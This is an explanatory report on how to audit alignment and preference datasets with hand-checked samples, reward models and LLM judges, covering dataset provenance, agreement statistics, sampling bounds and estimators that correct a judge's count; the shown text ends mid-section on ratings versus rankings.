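# How reliable are LLM judges, reward models and hand-checked samples for auditing alignment data?

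## Alignment data and the three ways of checking it

A large language model (LLM) that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it in a further stage called post-training. The records they use, called alignment data, consist of requests with good answers and comparisons between better and worse answers. The model learns from mistakes in these records as readily as from the rest. But a dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of records, and hardly anyone reads them all. Instead, auditors have people read a small sample, score the answers with a reward model (a model trained to give an answer a single score), or rate them with an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade). These checks often disagree, and how far to trust each one depends partly on what the records are and where they came from.

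### Two kinds of record

Instruction data pair a prompt with an answer that the model should learn to imitate. Preference data pair a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, illustrates both with the same toy sentence:

| Kind of record | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
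| Instruction | The sky is | blue. |
| Preference | The sky is | chosen: blue. rejected: green. |

Real records are longer, and many contain several turns of conversation, but they have the same fields.

Developers use preference data to train a reward model, or they train the assistant directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Before training on the pairs, they often train the model to imitate the chosen answers, as in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) and *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). The model therefore learns to imitate a chosen answer even if that answer was only better than a terrible one.

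### Who writes the answers and who labels them

PyTorch's *Preference datasets*, another software guide, defines the chosen answer as the one a human annotator preferred, but that is no longer true for much of the data in use. Models wrote nearly all the answers in the four datasets that recur in audits, and supplied most or all of the labels in two of them.

Anthropic-HH is the oldest of the four datasets. To build it, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and pick one of two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the picked reply is the worse one. (Yeh and Li's summary of the dataset reverses this.)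 The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They vetted workers on their writing, not their labelling, and at the time roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with GPT-4. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers, and a judge may share the faults of the model that wrote the text.

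Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, returned to human annotation. At least three annotators rated every answer on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and two more rated it when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. People wrote only 5.9% of the answers. The original labels are ratings rather than choices between answers, and researchers derive preference pairs in different ways. Yeh and Li use a later version in which crowdworkers compared the two answers directly, whereas Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, build pairs from the mean ratings. Two audits of HelpSteer2 may therefore cover different labels.

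The Tulu 3 preference mixture, which accompanies a family of open models, follows UltraFeedback's recipe with newer models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), four models answer each prompt and GPT-4o rates each answer on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is picked at random from the lower-rated answers, so it may be the worst answer or nearly tied with the best. For about 20,000 pairs, the labels come from how the pairs are built, not from ratings. GPT-4o rewrites a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the relaxed prompt becomes the rejected answer to the original. The mixture is still used in research, including in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) emerges during training.

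| Dataset | Answers from | Labels from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | about 169,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 ratings | 63,967 prompts, four answers each |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly models, some people | Three to five human raters per answer | 10,681 prompts, two answers each |
| Tulu 3 mixture (8B version) | A pool of models | GPT-4o ratings, some by construction | 271,409 pairs |

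Cost explains much of the move to model labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, whereas they pay about one cent for a helpfulness comparison that models both write and label. But *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that when a judge relabelled 155,577 human-labelled pairs, its labels matched the human ones only 68% of the time. The match rate alone doesn't show which label was wrong in the other 32%.

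### How each check works

To check a dataset by hand, auditors write down what counts as a defect, draw records at random, and read each prompt with its answers. For preference data, it helps to hide the labels, choose the better answer, and then compare that choice with the label. The share of defective records in the sample is an estimate of the flaw rate, the share in the whole dataset. At least two people should read the same records, because with only one reader it is unclear whether a flagged record is bad or the reader's judgment is unusual. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs from Anthropic-HH and found about 63% agreement. They also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

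The second check uses a reward model. Developers train one by showing it preference pairs and adjusting it so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The auditor then runs both answers of a record through the model and subtracts:

reward gap = r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected)

If "blue" scores 2.5 and "green" scores 0.5, the gap is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual training set-up, a gap of g corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−g) that a labeller would prefer the chosen answer. A gap of 2 means 88%, a gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of −1 means 27%. A negative gap is therefore a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one, because even if the probabilities are accurate, about a quarter of labellers would make a choice that gives a gap of −1.

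An auditor still has to decide where to draw the line. Yeh and Li test two approaches:

- Train eight reward models on the dataset under audit, average their gaps, and treat the lowest 10 to 40% of records as mislabelled.
- Take six public reward models and let them vote, so that a label counts as wrong when more than half of them (or, in a stricter version, all of them) score the rejected answer higher.

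The first approach is circular because the models learn from the labels they are supposed to check. Public models can have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Djuhera and colleagues describe their reward model as independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they used it to audit.

Reward gaps suit preference data much better than instruction data, which has only one answer per prompt and so no gap. Raw scores, which an auditor could use instead, aren't comparable across prompts if they come from a Bradley–Terry model. As Wang and colleagues point out, adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves such a model's comparisons between answers to the same prompt unchanged. Their own reward models avoid this problem by predicting human ratings on a fixed scale from 0 to 4.

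An LLM judge needs instructions but no training for the task. Yeh and Li give GPT-4o the question and both answers in random order, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second. The instructions ask it to score each answer from 1 to 10 and then explain the scores. The criteria include helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail. The label counts as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher, but not if the scores tie. The explanation can't influence the scores, because the model writes it after them. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 write its reasons first.

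The other common format is a pairwise choice, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Banerjee and colleagues ask the same judge 32 times per pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and take the majority vote. For instruction data, a judge can rate a single answer or the prompt alone.

According to Yeh and Li, judging the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o costs about $350. Human labels for the same pairs would cost around $209,000 at $1.30 a pair. That rate also covers holding the conversations, so rereading alone should be cheaper, but the difference helps explain why people usually check only a sample while models judge the whole dataset.

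### What an audit may look for

"Quality" covers several defects, and a check that finds one can be useless for another.

- A swapped label marks the worse answer as chosen. This is the defect that reward gaps and pairwise judging target most directly.
- Both answers may be bad. The label can be perfectly correct and the record still harmful, particularly if the chosen answer doubles as instruction data. A reward gap won't reveal this, because two poor answers can have the same gap as two good ones.
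- An answer may contain a factual error. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Reward models have the same weakness. In one hand-written test, Bai and colleagues' models strongly favoured a fluent, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections over an honest admission of ignorance.
- The prompt may be unclear, in which case there may be no right label to recover. Djuhera and colleagues had a judge rate prompts from very poor to excellent, and about 35% of HelpSteer2's came out as average or worse.
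- The record may contain unsafe content. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to flag harmful or illegal material, profanity and bias, and to skip records with personal information. In data built to teach refusal, a harmful rejected answer is there on purpose, so an auditor has to look at which side the content is on.
- A pattern may be visible only across many records. If chosen answers are usually the longer ones, a model can learn that length is quality, though no single record is wrong. Cui and colleagues worried about writing style in this way. They included stronger and weaker models from the same series, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers.

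The last of these is hard to find with any of the three checks as auditors normally run them, because each check is applied to one record at a time. Finding a pattern requires comparing the chosen answers as a group with the rejected ones.

### Measuring the checks themselves

Two numbers describe how well a check finds a given defect. Sensitivity is the share of flawed records that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound records that it passes. If 100 of 1,000 pairs have swapped labels, a judge that flags 70 of them has a sensitivity of 70%. If it also passes 810 of the 900 sound pairs, its specificity is 90%. The same judge will have different figures for factual errors. Calculating either number requires knowing which records are truly flawed, and an auditor usually doesn't know that.

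What auditors can nearly always measure is agreement between two raters, human or machine. Raw agreement flatters them when defects are rare. Say two raters each flag 10 of 100 records, and 5 of the flagged records are the same:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 records, or 90%. But two people flagging 10% of records at random would both flag a record 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which already gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

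kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. For ratings on a scale, Wang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which counts a 0 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 0 against a 1.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. On helpfulness comparisons, Banerjee and colleagues' two human annotators agreed 80% of the time and two LLM judges agreed 84%, but kappa was higher for the humans (0.58) than for the judges (0.44). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement for the humans and roughly 71% for the judges.

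Even a high kappa shows only that raters agree. A check is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time, and valid if that verdict is right. A rule that always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, as is a typical reward model, which always returns the same score for the same text. Banerjee and colleagues found that, on average, 91.9% of their labelling judge's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. (Coin flips would average about 57%.) They note that this doesn't show that a judge reflects human preferences. Their comparison with people used a different judge, which matched the two annotators on 72% and 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons. Agreement with people is also only a proxy for correctness, as the broken links in Anthropic-HH suggest.

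Agreement can also rise without any label becoming more accurate. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final dataset. Clearer guidelines probably explain some of the increase and may well have improved the labels. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar ratings for each answer and dropped records on which raters still differed widely, which raises kappa whether or not the majority was right.

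## What statistics says about small samples and imperfect graders

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires records of known quality, which usually come from people reading a sample. How much a sample can establish depends on its size and how people choose it. The size of the dataset barely matters. A random sample of 200 records gives almost the same precision for a dataset of a million as for one of ten thousand.

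### What a random sample can show

Suppose people read 200 randomly drawn records and find nothing wrong. The flaw rate needn't be zero, since a small share of bad records can easily miss the sample. If a share p of the dataset is flawed, the chance of drawing 200 sound records in a row is (1 − p)^200, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. A higher flaw rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the readers can put the flaw rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. For a clean sample of n records the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

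| Records read, all sound | Flaw rate still possible (95% confidence) | Flawed records that allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Once readers find some flaws, they need an interval with two ends. A good choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed share s in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

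[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer finds 20 flawed records in a random sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true flaw rate is 6.6% to 14.9%. That is a wide range for an afternoon or more of reading, and halving its width takes about four times as many records.

The simpler textbook interval, s ± z√(s(1 − s)/n), fails when a sample has no flaws, because it gives 0% ± 0%. The bootstrap, a popular method that redraws records from the sample, fails in the same way because the redrawn records have no flaws either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared these methods in simulations. For yes/no outcomes, it recommends the Wilson interval for samples of 15 to 100 and advises against the bootstrap for samples below 100.

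These intervals account only for sampling error and don't allow for the inconsistency of human reviewers. They also assume that the sample is random. The first 200 rows of a mixture may all come from one source, in which case they give no information about the others.

Small samples usually miss rare defects. If 250 records in a million are flawed, a sample of 500 has about a 12% chance of containing even one. Someone would have to read about 12,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing one. Missing the flawed records hardly matters if the defect is a typo, but it might matter a lot if somebody planted them on purpose.

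### Reading more of the suspect records

Auditors can get more out of the same amount of reading if a cheap check sorts the dataset first. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups (strata), draw at random within each group, and then combine the results according to the size of each group:

flaw rate = Σ (group's share of the dataset × flaw rate in the group)

Suppose a judge flags 10,000 of 100,000 records. People read 100 flagged records and find 40 flawed, then read 100 passed records and find 2 flawed. The raw count is 42 out of 200, or 21%, but flagged records make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the dataset. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives an estimate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%, so the raw figure is about 3.6 times too high.

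Done properly, stratifying also makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error here is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 200 records drawn from the whole dataset. Reading fewer flagged records and more passed ones (about 56 and 144) would have reduced it to 1.2 points, because the passed group is nine times as large and a small error in its flaw rate changes the overall estimate more. The passed group also contains 1,800 of the estimated 5,800 flawed records, and an auditor can learn that the judge misses 31% of the flaws only by reading some of that group.

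If the aim is to find flawed records, the advice reverses, and people should mostly read what the judge flagged. In the earlier example of 250 flawed records in a million, a judge that catches 90% of the flawed records and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones would flag about 10,200 records, of which 225 are flawed. Reading 500 of the flagged records would turn up about 11 flawed ones. This works only if the judge can recognise the particular defect, and it doesn't make it any easier to show that the records the judge passed are clean.

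Reweighting is possible because the auditor knows each record's chance of selection, and the same principle allows more flexible designs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a design that adapts which records people read as the audit goes on, with intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops. In its simulations, the intervals remained valid when a whole panel of judges failed together on about 8% of the records, and when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. The guarantee comes from selecting records for human reading at random, so better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed.

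### Correcting a judge's count

A judge can rate every record, which removes the luck of the draw but leaves the judge's own mistakes. Suppose it flags 18% of a dataset, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. The flagged share mixes real flaws with false alarms:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

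true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 16%

As a check, 1,000 records would include 160 flawed ones, and the judge would catch 96 of them. It would also flag 84 of the 840 sound records, for a total of 180 flags. The raw figure of 18% is close to the true 16% only because the 64 misses and 84 false alarms nearly cancel out.

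If the specificity is 0.85 instead, the same 18% implies a true rate of 6.7%. At 0.82 it implies zero, and below that the formula gives a negative number. A difference of a few points in specificity, which an auditor may have estimated from a few dozen records, can therefore change whether the dataset appears to have a serious problem or none.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend titles missing from a catalogue, specificity on one film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected for grader error fell below zero. Even much larger calibration sets leave considerable uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments, using a specificity of 91/94. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about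 1% to 9%, and the study includes that uncertainty in its final intervals.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a condition for when the correction beats having people label the same number of records directly. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the records are flawed. At a flaw rate of 10%, both must reach about 93%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

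### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid intervals from any machine-learning system's predictions, however poor. In a data audit it has three steps:

1. The judge rates the whole dataset.
2. People read a random sample of it.
3. The auditor measures how far the judge's flagged share in the sample is from the human one, and shifts the judge's overall figure by that amount.

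Say the judge flags 18% of the dataset. In a random sample of 200 it flags 40 records (20%), while people find 36 flawed (18%). The judge overcounts by 2 points in the sample, so the estimate for the dataset is 18% − 2% = 16%, with no need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

If the judge is poor, the shift is itself noisy, and the result can be worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that depends on how informative the judge turns out to be:

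estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in dataset − judge's share in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses the human sample alone. A λ of about 0.46 suits the judge in this example and gives an estimate of 18% + 0.46 × (18% − 20%) = 17.1%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, worked out the variance of each method when people label a random subset. Their formulas give the following margins for the running example (a true flaw rate of 16%, sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.90, 200 human labels and a very large dataset):

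| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the same 200 labels as calibration | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.5 points |

The judge, after reading the entire dataset, has narrowed the margin by about half a point. With Rogan–Gladen it nearly doubled it.

The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration records don't need to have the same flaw rate as the dataset. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the rates differ, whereas prediction-powered inference doesn't. An auditor might, for instance, calibrate the judge on a set where half of the records are flawed, so that the sensitivity estimate is based on a decent number of flawed records. However, the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets.

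That condition is hard to meet, because a judge's errors vary with the task and with whose answers it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for the other produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Seventeen models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, so a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset could easily mislead in the same way.

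Auditors often make comparisons, for example between a dataset before and after filtering, and these are risky even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of yes/no verdicts, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a difference that wasn't there about 37% of the time, against the intended 5%. In a constructed example, Arawjo biased a judge toward long answers and had it compare two versions of a writing tool, where the better version wrote shorter answers. The judge's scores showed no difference (−0.08 points out of 25), even though its agreement with people looked excellent. Prediction-powered inference with 15 human-labelled items per version estimated the gain at 1.43 points, close to the true 1.5. A filter that removes long or short answers could distort a judge's before-and-after comparison in the same way.

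Arawjo also gives some practical thresholds. The quantity to look at is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With n human labels in a dataset of N records, the judge makes them worth

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label as informative as roughly one and a half labels without the judge, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In the running example ρ² is 0.23, so 200 labels are as informative as about 259. People should label at least 30 randomly drawn records (15 is the bare minimum). The auditor should adjust the judge's prompt on different records, because otherwise the judge will look better on the labelled sample than it is on the rest. Even if the judge agrees with people on all 30 records, the auditor should still apply the correction, because by the rule of three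 they could disagree on up to about 10% of all records.

An auditor who plans to use a judge should also avoid counting its verdicts as human labels when choosing the sample size. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the size and notes that counting verdicts this way makes samples too small.

### How many labels a judge can save

A more sophisticated estimator won't help much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit, summarized in the subtitle of *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*: "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". They studied model evaluation, where a judge marks a model's answers as right or wrong and people check a random few. They assume the estimate is unbiased and uses only the judge's verdicts and the human labels, not the text of the prompts.

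Under those assumptions, a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts it supplies. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, so in that case the judge can at most double the value of the labels. They expect this to be normal with new models, which are often better than the judge.

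The proof concerns only two yes/no variables, so it also applies to data, though its condition means something different there. For preference labels, the proof carries over exactly, with the original labeller replacing the evaluated model. If the judge picks the better answer no more often than the dataset's labels do, it can't reduce the human reading by more than half.

That condition probably holds for many datasets. The previous section mentioned a judge that matched human labels on 68% of pairs, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 68.34%, for about 55,000 comparisons by LMArena users. Human votes are noisy, so such a judge may be right more than 68% of the time. But suppose it is right 68% of the time, and 85% of a dataset's labels are correct. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect labels, ρ² is about 0.07,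 and using the judge helps as much as collecting 8% more human labels.

For other defects, a judge can beat the factor of two only if its rate of agreement with people exceeds the share of records that are sound. If 5% of records are flawed, it must agree with people on more than 95% of records. The cleaner the dataset, the harder this is. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a gain above two. The judge in the running example agrees with the truth on 85.2% of records, just above the 84% that are sound, but the gain is only a factor of 1.3. In the cleaner dataset, a judge that passes every record would agree with people on 95% of them and add no information.

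The cap on savings rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many errors as there are flawed records can save up to three quarters of the labels. Dorner and colleagues note that this can happen when judging is much easier than the task. In alignment data, that might apply to easily checked instructions like "answer in under 100 words", but it seems less likely for subtle factual errors. In the paper's experiments on two benchmarks, yes/no judging exceeded the factor of two only when strong models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

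A judge that is nearly useless for measuring a dataset can still help clean it by finding bad records. In the running example, 53% of the flagged records are flawed, compared with 16% overall, so people who read the flagged records find flaws more than three times as fast as they would by reading records at random.

One way around the limit is to accept some bias in the estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the flaw rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. They use the human labels to compute these ranges, which are a 75% interval for sensitivity and another for the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). The intervals narrow as labels accumulate. Restricting the error rates prevents absurd estimates, such as the negative flaw rates above, which are most likely when labels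 are scarce.

The gains are modest. On toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small model, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. The cut reached about 30% when Shen and colleagues also stratified by the judge's confidence. The method introduces some bias, and their analysis shows that when error rates are fixed at wrong values, the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data. When flaws are rare, the assumed false-alarm rate matters most. At a flaw rate of 5%, a mistake in that rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity. The method looks most useful when an auditor has few human labels, but those labels must still come from a random sample.

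### A worked audit of chemical records

bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, used many of these ideas on a dataset of experiments in breaking down PET plastic. A model (GPT-5.6 Luna) extracted the records from scientific papers, and a different one (GPT-OSS-120B) compared each record with its paper and accepted or rejected it. These aren't alignment data, and a judge with the source in front of it has an easier job than one that rates open-ended answers. But the design would suit an alignment dataset too.

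Before relying on the judge, the researchers ran it on 296 extracted records, along with a second grader, a program that matched each record against a hand-compiled table. They then read 112 of the records themselves: all those on which the graders disagreed, all those both had flagged, and a random sample of those both had accepted. In the table below, the 233 and the 4 are calculated by subtraction from their totals.

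| Graders' verdicts | Records | Read by people | Judge matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both flagged | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

The researchers report that the judge agreed with people on 96 of 112 records, or 85.7%. The sample over-represents difficult records, and weighting each group by its size raises agreement to (233 + 43 + 4) / 296 = 94.6%. Neither percentage measures how many of the flawed records the judge catches.

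Both graders had accepted 233 records, and all 49 of those that were checked were correct. The researchers took this as confirmation that the jointly accepted records were valid, but the sample is too small to confirm that. By the rule of three, 49 clean records still allow a flaw rate of up to about 6%. Because the group has only 233 records, the exact bound is slightly lower, at 12 flawed records, or about 5%. If there were 12, the judge's overall agreement with people would be 90.5% instead of 94.6%. In a large dataset, lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean records from the jointly accepted group.

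The third row is a warning about the opposite mistake. When both graders flagged a record, people upheld the flag in only 4 of 12 cases. The sample is small, but it shows that two quite different graders can wrongly flag the same record.

The researchers recommend that people review only the records on which graders disagree. That is a sensible way to find errors quickly, but in an audit it would have removed the 49 readings of records on which the graders agreed. Those readings are the only basis for an upper limit on the errors both graders miss.

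The judge accepted 67.5% of the full dataset of 3,942 records. It must have accepted at least 79% of the benchmark, because both graders accepted that many. Either the full dataset has more flaws or the judge wrongly rejects more records there, which is possible because the benchmark covered only one of the three chemical processes in the data. In any case, the remaining 32.5% can't serve as a flaw rate, because when people reviewed 120 of the judge's proposed corrections, 59 fixed a real error, but in 57 the original was equally valid. Having people check a couple of hundred records drawn at random from the 3,942 would show how much of that 32.5% reflects real flaws.

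## How consistent human reviewers are on the same records

Two people who read the same record often disagree, and sometimes they agree and are both wrong. The corrections in the previous section don't account for this error because they treat human verdicts as the truth. An auditor should know roughly how large the error is before using hand checks to correct other measurements.

### What developers report about their hand checks

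*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write about 52,000 instructions, starting from 175 written by people. One author read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one input and output. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%. Wang and colleagues still considered the data useful because most of the flawed records were in the right format or partly correct.

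An estimated 54% of records were fully valid, but sampling error alone means the true share could be between 47% and 61%. That range doesn't account for mistakes by the single reader who checked the records. The reader also had a stake in the result, though 54% is not a favorable one.

Later checks use different criteria. In *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sorted 100 Japanese records from each of two sources into three quality grades. A record counted as high quality if it followed the format and read fluently and naturally. The researchers left out exact factual accuracy because they wanted the data to teach a model to follow instructions, so a fluent false answer would pass. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which generated 15,000 instructions with each of three small models, reports that the majority are accurate,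 a description that would also fit the 54% in *Self-Instruct*.

Projects that pay for repeat annotation can report more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared the answers in each of the 40,476 released records. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code, and they could search the web but not use language models. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and a third settled disagreements. An LLM judge matched the settled labels 92.67% of the time. How good that is depends on how often the first two people disagreed. If they split on 10% of the answers, many of the judge's apparent errors could be cases where its label matched the outvoted person's.

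Outsiders can rarely measure how much reviewers agreed on a released dataset. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that very few public datasets include several annotations per record, and they tested their method on only two.

### How often labellers agree

Most published agreement figures for preference data are raw percentages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives 61.65% for crowdworkers who stated a single overall preference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared models' answers to 80 questions. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared one annotator's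 choices on 500 pairs with the majority choice of three others. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a six-point scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

| Labels | Raters compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26* |
| InstructGPT | Labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45* |
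| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | 0.23* |
| MT-Bench, ties left out | Labellers with each other | 81% | 0.62* |
| MT-Bench, ties counted | Labellers with each other | 63% | 0.45* |
| Bansal and colleagues | One annotator with the majority of three | 62.7% | 0.17* |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | Annotators with each other | | 0.489 (weighted) |
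| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | Annotators with each other | | 0.878 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Annotators with each other | | 0.890 (weighted) |

Only the HelpSteer figures were published with a correction for chance. The starred values are rough corrections calculated from the raw percentages, assuming chance agreement of 50% for a choice between two answers and 33% when a tie is a third option. Bansal and colleagues award half a point when only one side calls a tie, so random answers would score about 55% and their 62.7% is a weak result.

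Agreement varies partly because some pairs are harder to judge than others. The MT-Bench answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which makes many choices easy. Excluding ties also reduces the first-turn human comparisons from 721 to 479, and presumably removes the closest ones.

Filtering accounts for much of the high agreement in the HelpSteer figures, as it does for HelpSteer2's original ratings. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after outlying votes were removed, followed by the 10% of pairs whose remaining votes were more than two points apart. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average vote rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878.

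This kind of filter can produce high agreement even from random votes. If three annotators each pick one of the six options at random, and the filter discards every response pair with votes more than two points apart, only 60 of the 216 possible vote combinations remain. Weighted kappa among those is about 0.8. HelpSteer2's annotators clearly weren't guessing, since kappa was 0.489 before any filtering. But the filtered figure is of little use for predicting how well two new reviewers would agree on a new record, so the unfiltered one is a much better guide.

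Agreement also depends on the question. In HelpSteer2's original ratings, Wang and colleagues reached a final kappa of 0.793 for correctness but only 0.428 for coherence. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so there was little variation for raters to agree on. Splitting a broad question can help. In *Safe RLHF*, when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for overall preference.

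### Ratings against rankings

Reviewers can reach different verdicts when the form of the question changes. Bansal and colleagues collected two kinds of human feedback on the same answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. In one, people rated each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, collected independently, people picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices (a 5 beats a 4) and compared the two sets of verdicts.

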